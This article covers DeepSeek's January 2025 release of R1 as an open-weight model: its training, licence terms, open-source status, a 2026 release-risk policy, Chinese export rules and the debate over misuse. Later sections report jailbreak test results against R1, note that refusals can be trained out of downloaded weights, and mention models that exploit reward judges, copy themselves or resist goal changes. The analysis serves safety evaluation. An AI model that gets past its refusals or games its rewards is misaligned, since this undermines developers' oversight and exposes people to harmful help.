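# DeepSeek's release of R1 as an open-weight model under the MIT License

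## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and what the MIT License allows

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded it in 2023 and paid for its early work. DeepSeek began publishing language models in November of that year and published R1, its best-known release, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

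R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. People who have the weights can run and alter the model without going through its developer. The usual alternative is a hosted service, where the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website, an app or an API (a programming interface).

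DeepSeek (2025) announced R1's weights, a technical paper and an API on the same day. The API cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six smaller models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller models were useful because many people who could download R1 had no way to run it. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's own example instructions spread it over 16 data-centre chips. DeepSeek made the smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

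### Training and scores

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the text-predicting model underneath the V3 chatbot released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and the model is adjusted to score higher.

For R1-Zero the procedure was simple enough to state in full. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then scored them: it compared a mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran a piece of code against test cases. A further reward, of equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning in a marked-off section. DeepSeek deliberately used no second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges. Each answer's reward $r_i$ became an "advantage" by comparison with the rest of its group:

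$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Without the format reward, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal.

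Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model began to give longer answers and to check and revise its own work, although this training had given it no worked examples to copy. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

R1 was a corrected version of R1-Zero. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

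DeepSeek also used those 800,000 samples to make the small models. It took existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and fine-tuned them on the samples without reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the distilled model of the same size scored higher on every benchmark they report. R1's outputs were therefore valuable as training data, which is why the terms on which others may train on them matter.

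DeepSeek's yardstick was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in its version of December 2024:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
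| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek advertised "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", which is fair for mathematics and contest programming but generous for the last three rows. The o1 scores come from official reports because DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, so a gap of a point either way means little. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, provided some outside support for the claim. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's style-adjusted ranking. Newer models now score far higher than both R1 and o1, but the licence still governs every copy of R1.

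### What the licence grants

The MIT License is a short software license that has been used for decades. It lets anyone who obtains a copy of the licensed material use, change, distribute, sublicense and sell it without paying a fee. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*, a summary of DeepSeek's terms, lists only one condition, which is that any copies passed on must keep the copyright and permission notices. DeepSeek makes no promises about quality or safety and accepts no liability. A company can therefore sell a product that contains a modified version of R1 and keep its modifications secret.

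V3, released less than four weeks earlier, had more restrictive terms. Its code was under the MIT License, but its weights were under DeepSeek's own license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0*. That license already allowed free commercial use but banned eleven uses, including any military use, harming minors, harassment, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Chinese law governed the agreement, and disputes went to the courts of DeepSeek's home city.

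It is debatable how much protection DeepSeek gave up by dropping the old licence's list of prohibited uses. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, and DeepSeek had no obvious way to monitor what people did with a downloaded file. The list mattered more to law-abiding users, such as a defence contractor or a firm whose lawyers had to work out what "inappropriate content" covered. Those users also lost the old licence's express patent licence, because the MIT License does not mention patents.

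DeepSeek explained its choice of licence in a Chinese press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. The company said it had found that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". This explanation is plausible, since a standard licence spares every adopter a legal review, but it is incomplete. The preamble to the old licence justified the restrictions by citing the risk of misuse, and DeepSeek did not explain in the press release why that risk no longer called for them.

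DeepSeek also changed its terms on distillation. V3's license counted a model trained on V3's outputs as a derivative of V3, so the license's eleven prohibitions applied to the new model too. DeepSeek dropped this rule for R1, so people who run R1 themselves can train other models on its outputs. It also rewrote the user agreement of its hosted service to give customers the same permission.

Before R1, Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight family, so their licence is the natural comparison. According to KittyHawk AI's *License summary*, a cheat sheet that doesn't replace the contract, the Llama 3.3 licence permits commercial use but requires attribution, and a company whose service has more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate agreement with Meta. Meta also attaches an acceptable use policy. The attribution rule and the policy apply to everyone who uses the model,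 while the user threshold affects only a few very large companies.

### The distilled models and their upstream terms

Those Llama terms apply to part of DeepSeek's own release. DeepSeek's announcement put "code and models" under the MIT License, but six of the models were built on other companies' models. DeepSeek can license its own contributions to those six without cancelling the conditions the original owners set.

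The problem is slight for the four Qwen-based models. According to the copy of DeepSeek's model card that Novita AI hosts, they derive from Qwen 2.5 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, another permissive licence that mainly requires people to keep its text and notices and to mark the files they changed. DeepSeek also avoided the largest Qwen 2.5 model, whose licence has a user threshold like Meta's.

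The licensing of the two Llama-based models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is less clear. According to the same card, they derive from models under the Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licences. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed at the time that DeepSeek had attached an MIT License to them, and doubted that the two were compatible. KittyHawk AI takes the cautious reading that a distilled model inherits the licence of its base. On that reading, Meta's conditions still apply to the 70-billion-parameter model, and a business that wants only MIT terms can use R1 itself.

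Lawyers have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. For that reason, InfoQ (2024) reports, the main definition of open-source AI does not specify a legal mechanism for weights. If copyright does not apply, Meta's conditions bind mainly those who agreed to them as a contract.

### Whether R1 is open source

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the code for running the model and a description of its training, but not the training data or the full training code. It called R1 "fully open-source", and some press reports overstated what it had released. TechNode, for example, relayed a Chinese outlet's report that DeepSeek had opened R1's training source.

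Whether R1 counts as open source depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To meet its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. R1 meets only the requirement about parameters. A contributor to the OSI's forum noted in the thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* that an MIT License does not by itself satisfy the definition.

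Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit resource at Radboud University in the Netherlands, make the most detailed case against the label. They judged DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'" because the datasets were secret, the published code fell well short of what anyone would need to repeat the training, and the model card didn't discuss risks or biases. They also described the weights as being under DeepSeek's custom licence, which was true of V3 but not of R1. Their other criticisms still hold. Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, similarly rated R1 low on six of seven measures of data transparency and medium on the other, marginally worse overall than OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

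OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not include such material on purpose. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because DeepSeek has not released the dataset.

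One defense of the release is that the weights are what people actually need. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, partly supports this view, explaining that training data is not equivalent to source code because researchers do not necessarily need it to modify a trained model. Withholding the raw data therefore does not disqualify R1 as open source. But the definition also requires the training code and a proper description of the data, both of which R1 lacks.

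A better reply is that DeepSeek disclosed a lot. The paper went through peer review at *Nature*, which removes another of Blankvoort and Dingemanse's objections, and DeepSeek added details during the review about the kinds of data it had used. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called this "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised paper gives the training settings, the number of questions in each subject and the methods that failed. DeepSeek also says in it that it is releasing its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data to the public, but gives the web address only as "xxx". The reviewers received the data as an attachment. The paper would not let anyone rebuild V3-Base, the model from which R1 was trained.

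Linux Foundation Europe's *Open Source AI* praised DeepSeek for widening access to the best models. In the European index's August 2026 list, R1 ranks around the middle, above Meta's Llama models. Skywork-OR1, which another developer built on R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, ranks far higher. Evidently, others could build on R1 more openly than DeepSeek had built R1 itself. This is a strong argument for the value of the release, but it doesn't change which label fits R1.

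By the OSI's definition, R1 is an open-weight model and DeepSeek's description of it was wrong. That definition may not remain the standard, however. In 2026 the G7 governments published a paper on AI openness. According to tecosystems' *The G7 on Open Source vs. Open Weights*, the paper treats openness as a matter of degree and sorts models into four tiers. The lowest tier is for weights whose licence restricts their use, such as Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's original release of V3. R1 belongs in the next tier, for weights and the code to run them under a true open-source licence. The two higher tiers both require the full training code.

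## Whether DeepSeek kept its later models as open

DeepSeek has released its later models on much the same terms as R1. The weights of its main models can be downloaded, mostly under the MIT License, but the company still does not publish its training data. R1's licence covers only R1, so it did not require DeepSeek to keep later models open.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves that the company would not go closed-source. His reasoning was partly commercial. He said that secrecy gives a company only a short lead when a technology is changing fast, and that a strong technical ecosystem was worth more to DeepSeek. In its official description of how its models work, DeepSeek calls itself a research team "adhering to an open-source approach".

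These are statements of intention. DeepSeek does not appear to have made a binding promise, which would give outsiders grounds to complain if the next model stayed closed. In December 2026 it published a risk policy that reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and listed the conditions under which it would withhold them.

### The releases after R1

Between R1 and the first version of V4, DeepSeek published the weights of each main model within days of putting it online:

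| Release | Date | Licence for the weights | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | MIT | within about a day of the hosted launch |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | MIT | within about a day |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | MIT | within about two days |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | MIT | same day |
| V4 preview | April 2026 | MIT | same day |

DeepSeek released V3-0324, an update to its V3 chat model, under the MIT License and dropped V3's list of banned uses. From then on, people could use its ordinary chat models as freely as R1.

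DeepSeek then released an updated V4-Pro in August 2026, followed by V4.1-Flash, which it updated again in October. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the company's downloadable weights as "primarily" under the MIT License. That wording allows for exceptions, so a business should read the licence file of the model it wants.

DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental vision model, ten days after the API. Until then, customers could use the model only on DeepSeek's servers. Putting a model online and publishing its weights are separate decisions, and DeepSeek can wait as long as it likes between them.

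DeepSeek never published the weights of at least one hosted model, R1-Lite-Preview, which predates R1. It put the model on its website in November 2024 and said that an open version was coming. Two months later it published R1, which was stronger, so users lost little.

DeepSeek has also published code and technical reports. In February 2025 it released code for several tools it uses to train and run its models, and it has since released DeepInfer, its inference software, which runs finished models and serves their answers to users. It wrote technical reports for larger releases such as V3.2, while updates such as V3-0324 and R1-0528 came with little more than a model card, a short description published alongside the weights.

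Training data remains the main gap in DeepSeek's openness. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. DeepSeek had said that it collects public information from the internet and gets proprietary datasets from outside suppliers, but this is too general for anyone to check what went into a model. Few developers share both their data and their training code, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on Chinese open-weight models. On data and training code, DeepSeek's later models are about as open as R1 was.

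### How the December 2026 risk policy works

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Cheng (程, 2026) describes the summary in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Zhao (赵, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek defines loss of control as when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's examples include a model that copies itself, resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

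In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask first what the model can do, then whether it is inclined to do it, and then whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (刘, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek asks about inclination separately because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so.

DeepSeek can run guardrails, the filters and monitoring around a model, on its own servers and improve them after launch. People who download the weights don't get those guardrails, so DeepSeek approves hosted and open-weight releases separately. A model that it has cleared for its website may still fail the assessment for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model again with the server-side guardrails switched off.

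This test is sensible, but because it uses the model exactly as published, it could understate what a determined user would get out of it. Even without server-side filters, the model has whatever refusal behavior DeepSeek trained into it, and people who have the weights can train that behavior away.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models:

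| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

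A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy draws on the red-line categories in a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under the policy, DeepSeek keeps the weights of L3 models private by default and may publish them only if it concludes from its analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin.

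TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's overall ranking does not decide its tier. A model that is mediocre overall could still reach L3 for cyberattacks.

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the weights in phases and should prefer mitigations that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the obvious candidate, because a filter on a server doesn't affect downloaded copies. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Technology's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

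### What the tiers measure

The boundary between L1 and L2 depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If anyone can already download a more dangerous model, withholding a less dangerous one prevents very little harm. DeepSeek also considers the benefits of a release, since defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines and outside researchers can use it to build safety tools.

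A relative standard is a problem because other companies' releases can change it. Suppose a careless competitor releases an open-weight model that is very good at finding ways into computer networks. If DeepSeek's own model is slightly weaker at this, it becomes L1 in that area and no longer needs a red-line analysis or a committee vote. Similarly, a model that is L3 today because it matches the best closed systems will fall to L2 once OpenAI or Anthropic offers something better, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

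DeepSeek partly addresses this in two ways. L2 models still need a red-line analysis, and a red line should not move when a competitor releases a new product. DeepSeek's evaluators must also record both the marginal and cumulative risk each release contributes, which in principle lets them detect small increases that add up to a large one. Neither measure does much about L1, where DeepSeek uses existing open-weight models as its baseline, however dangerous they are.

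R1 is a useful test case. DeepSeek had no such policy in January 2025, so the following is inferred from public benchmarks, which are only rough proxies for the dangerous abilities the policy covers.

R1 reasoned better than the open-weight models that came before it, including V3, so it would have been at least L2 wherever reasoning adds to the danger. Whether it reached L3 depends on how it compared with OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, a crude proxy for chemical and biological knowledge, R1 scored about four points below o1, which suggests L2. For cyberattacks, either tier is defensible, because R1 was level with o1 at repairing real software but clearly behind at editing code. The two models have no comparable scores for manipulation or loss of control.

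R1's rating also depends on which closed model it is compared with. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described DeepSeek's reasoning model as a competitor to o1, but also called o1 significantly less powerful than its successor, o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. DeepSeek now compares its models with closed ones available through an API. That standard would have excluded o3 and made L3 easier for R1 to reach.

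L2 therefore seems the best guess for R1, with a reasonable case for L3 in cyberattacks. Either result would have required a red-line analysis and a committee vote before release. Release would still have been possible, because DeepSeek can publish even an L3 model if it finds a sufficient margin.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee makes the decision. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when needed. DeepSeek also requires the people who run safety evaluations to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. This guards against product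 teams evaluating their own work, but all regular committee members work for DeepSeek.

The committee also has a lot of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and that it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. The policy requires only an internal record. An outsider reading the policy therefore can't tell how strict "sufficient margin" is.

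DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card must list the risk areas DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including those of any outside evaluations, and give the reasons for releasing the model. DeepSeek will publish a full technical report only where it considers one appropriate. It has shown some willingness to allow outside evaluation by commissioning Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4-Pro. Concordia published its findings on 25 November.

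Open weights also let anyone with enough computing power repeat the test without guardrails and compare the results with the model card, which closed models don't allow. Outsiders would probably discover a badly wrong assessment, but by then DeepSeek could not recall the weights.

Liu doubts that AI companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to understate a model's risks while it competes through open releases, but if it later earns more from its hosted service, it will have a reason to overstate them. Outsiders with only a summary to go on would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek was acting out of caution or self-interest.

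It is also unclear how the policy fits with the MIT License. According to Cheng, DeepSeek's measures for open-weight releases include licence agreements and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms in all four risk areas, but the MIT License has no such terms. To apply them to downloaded weights, DeepSeek would have to attach a separate policy or return to a licence like V3's original one. ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to stay with MIT.

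### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may also influence what DeepSeek publishes. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 23 of them under artificial intelligence, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

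Developers would not need an export licence to sell access to a model through an API, a website or an app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests this would let companies such as DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of transfers of the technology itself. Publishing weights is much closer to such a transfer, since a foreign user gets the whole model.

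The ministries nevertheless propose lighter controls on open releases. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls, so R1 and the other models DeepSeek has already published should be unaffected. Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for new releases, which would in most cases let a developer export as soon as it had filed. The stated aim is to encourage open-source development.

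An automatic licence applies only to technology on the restricted list. The ministries propose to ban some exports outright, including AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026) says the ban would also cover models of any size trained on what China classes as "core data", while models trained on "important data" would go on the restricted list. Presumably a developer could not avoid the ban by releasing a banned model openly.

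The thresholds in circulation also come from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account. It lists, as examples, more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten, but does not specify whether a model has to meet one of them or all. The body of the ministry's announcement contains no such figures and refers readers to an annex for the technical scope. Caixin (财新网, 2026), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, separately reports the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

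R1 would have been far below the two numerical limits. It has 671 billion parameters, about a third of 2 trillion. A standard rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in use for each token, times the number of training tokens. V3-Base, on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

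That is about one-thirtieth of 10²⁶. But a small, efficient model could meet the top-ten criterion. If that criterion applies on its own, it is the one most likely to cover DeepSeek's flagship models.

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the deal. The ministry evidently had ordinary commercial contracts in mind, and it isn't clear what a developer should enter for a free file that anyone in the world can download.

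DeepSeek seems to have continued releasing models openly after registering. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account did not name the models, and it was arguing that China had not blocked AI exports, so it had a reason to pick cases that went smoothly. Still, the report suggests registration did not stop open releases in the first week.

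The government has considered stricter limits than those in the October draft. AsiaOne cites a July 2026 Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Automatic licensing is a concession in a catalogue that the ministries have revised several times since 2001, and they could narrow the concession in a later revision even if DeepSeek's policy did not change.

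## The dispute over misuse and the worldwide spread of the weights

No later risk policy or export rule can reach the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. The case against the release starts from that fact:

1. R1 can help people cause serious harm.
2. Its refusals are weak, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.
3. People who download the weights don't get the guardrails that DeepSeek runs on its servers.
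4. DeepSeek cannot recall the weights.
5. So the release added an unacceptable amount of risk.

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises that anyone can download the model and alter its safety mechanisms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in early 2025 about R1's lack of refusals. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, came out nine days after R1 and warned that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model.

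The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first four claims are all true. A chemistry textbook can help a poisoner, has no way to refuse a reader, and can't be recalled once sold, yet few people would ban it on those grounds. Most of the disagreement is about a further premise the argument needs, that R1 gives people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere and that this marginal risk outweighs the good the release does.

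### Whether R1 can help with serious harm

In the version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, can make R1 produce dangerous content, and that its reasoning ability can make the resulting plans more workable. They do not estimate the size of this effect.

Amodei told the *ChinaTalk* podcast in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons, because nothing blocked it from answering. He also said he did not think the models of the time were dangerous in this way, though later ones might be. Because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, his second remark is more persuasive than his first.

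The two remarks are compatible because a model that complies with a harmful request may still not help much. Its answer may be wrong, or no better than what a search engine finds. To measure how much a model helps, researchers would have to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group got with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The main tests of R1 counted answers and refusals, so they provide little evidence of how much harm the model enables.

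Real cases of misuse would be better evidence, but they are hard to trace to the weights. A copy run privately sends no logs to DeepSeek, and text from R1 looks much like text from any other model. Any count of known cases would probably understate the misuse.

Ability is easier to measure, and it has grown since R1. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains, CAISI gave each model $i$ a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and fitted them so that the chance of success is

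$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better. On a set of hard hacking challenges, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini also solved 32%.

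CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. This gap is reassuring about any single release, because people with access to the best hosted models already have something stronger. But if dangerous abilities spread at the same pace as abilities overall, anyone can download them, without the guardrails on closed models, about eight months after they first appear.

### How well the refusals hold

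The best-known test came within weeks of R1's release. Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking method on R1. The model blocked none of them. The researchers put several other models through the same test, and Futurism and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* give some of the results:

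| Model | Are the weights public? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 96% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 36% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 26% |

The gap between R1 and Llama is two prompts out of 50, which could easily be chance. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so anyone who wanted a large downloadable model that would answer harmful requests already had one. R1 added better reasoning. The prompts also cover very different harms. SecurityWeek lists copyright violations, misinformation and chemical weapons among HarmBench's categories, so a 100% failure rate doesn't mean R1 is equally dangerous in all of them.

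CAISI ran a larger evaluation in September 2025, comparing R1, its May update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's superiors clearly had a preferred result. But the gap is too large for that preference to explain, and it is consistent with Cisco's findings.

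DeepSeek's own evaluation is less critical. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and their own questions, and rated its built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated R1 as much safer with the filter that DeepSeek runs around its hosted model. Much of the disagreement with Cisco and CAISI disappears when ordinary requests are considered separately from attacks. R1 refuses many harmful questions asked plainly, but its refusals fail under deliberate attack. Guo and colleagues also found that jailbreaks made R1 less safe.

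DeepSeek has since replaced all these models, but the weakness seems to have lasted. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the safety organisation FAR.AI, found V4-Pro's safeguards brittle. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

Weak safety practice is not specific to Chinese companies or to open weights. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to the American company xAI and to the French company Mistral, which came last.

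### Missing guardrails and permanent copies

DeepSeek's own results support the claim about guardrails, since the company rated R1 much safer with the filter than without it. Companies that host R1 for customers can add their own filters, and careful ones will, but someone who means harm will leave them off.

Nobody can recall the weights. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak for a hosted model can often block it for every user at once, but FAR.AI points out that a shared bypass for downloaded weights keeps working indefinitely.

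The release cannot be undone, but R1 will never reason better than it did in January 2025 unless someone trains it further, while the tools that defenders use keep improving. Anyone looking for a capable model to misuse would now choose a newer one.

Because released weights can't be recalled, safety testing has to come before release. Guo and colleagues published their safety evaluation about eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. A bad result at that point could have led to a fix in a hosted model, but with R1 it could only inform people who already had the model. DeepSeek belatedly addressed this criticism in its December 2026 policy, which requires testing before release.

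### What the release added, and what it was good for

The marginal-risk reply works fairly well for R1. Llama complied with almost as many harmful prompts in Cisco's test, o1 was about as capable and was already available to paying customers, and even Amodei did not think current models were dangerous. The reply is weaker as a defense of releasing every model, because small additions to risk can accumulate.

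The reply also leaves out the benefits, one of which is outside inspection. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips, without asking DeepSeek for access, and found that DeepSeek had chosen flattering benchmarks. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with US models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Outsiders can test a hosted model too, but the developer can change it or cut off their access.

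Private use is another benefit. A hospital or law firm can run R1 on its own machines without sending confidential text to an outside company. Security teams can do the same with code they are not allowed to share, and they can study how attackers might use the model. These advantages go mostly to organisations with technical staff, which are also the ones most able to run a model safely.

Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. Once a customer has a copy of a model, no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price. DeepSeek competes with US models on price, but it is not always cheaper. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, one US model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

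None of these benefits would outweigh a mass-casualty risk if a model created one. For R1, the evidence of such a risk is thin and the benefits are real, so the release looks defensible in hindsight. But DeepSeek did much less than it should have to establish that before the release.

### How far the weights and the practice spread

According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems can fetch the same files many times and one company may serve thousands of people from a single copy.

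Modified versions show more clearly that people built on the weights. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports CAISI's finding that modified versions of Chinese models outnumber those of the major US providers' models combined. One of the best-known modified versions of R1 is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity published in February 2025 after retraining the model to answer questions that R1 avoided for political reasons. Removing safety refusals takes much the same kind of work as removing political censorship, and a developer who publishes weights permits both.

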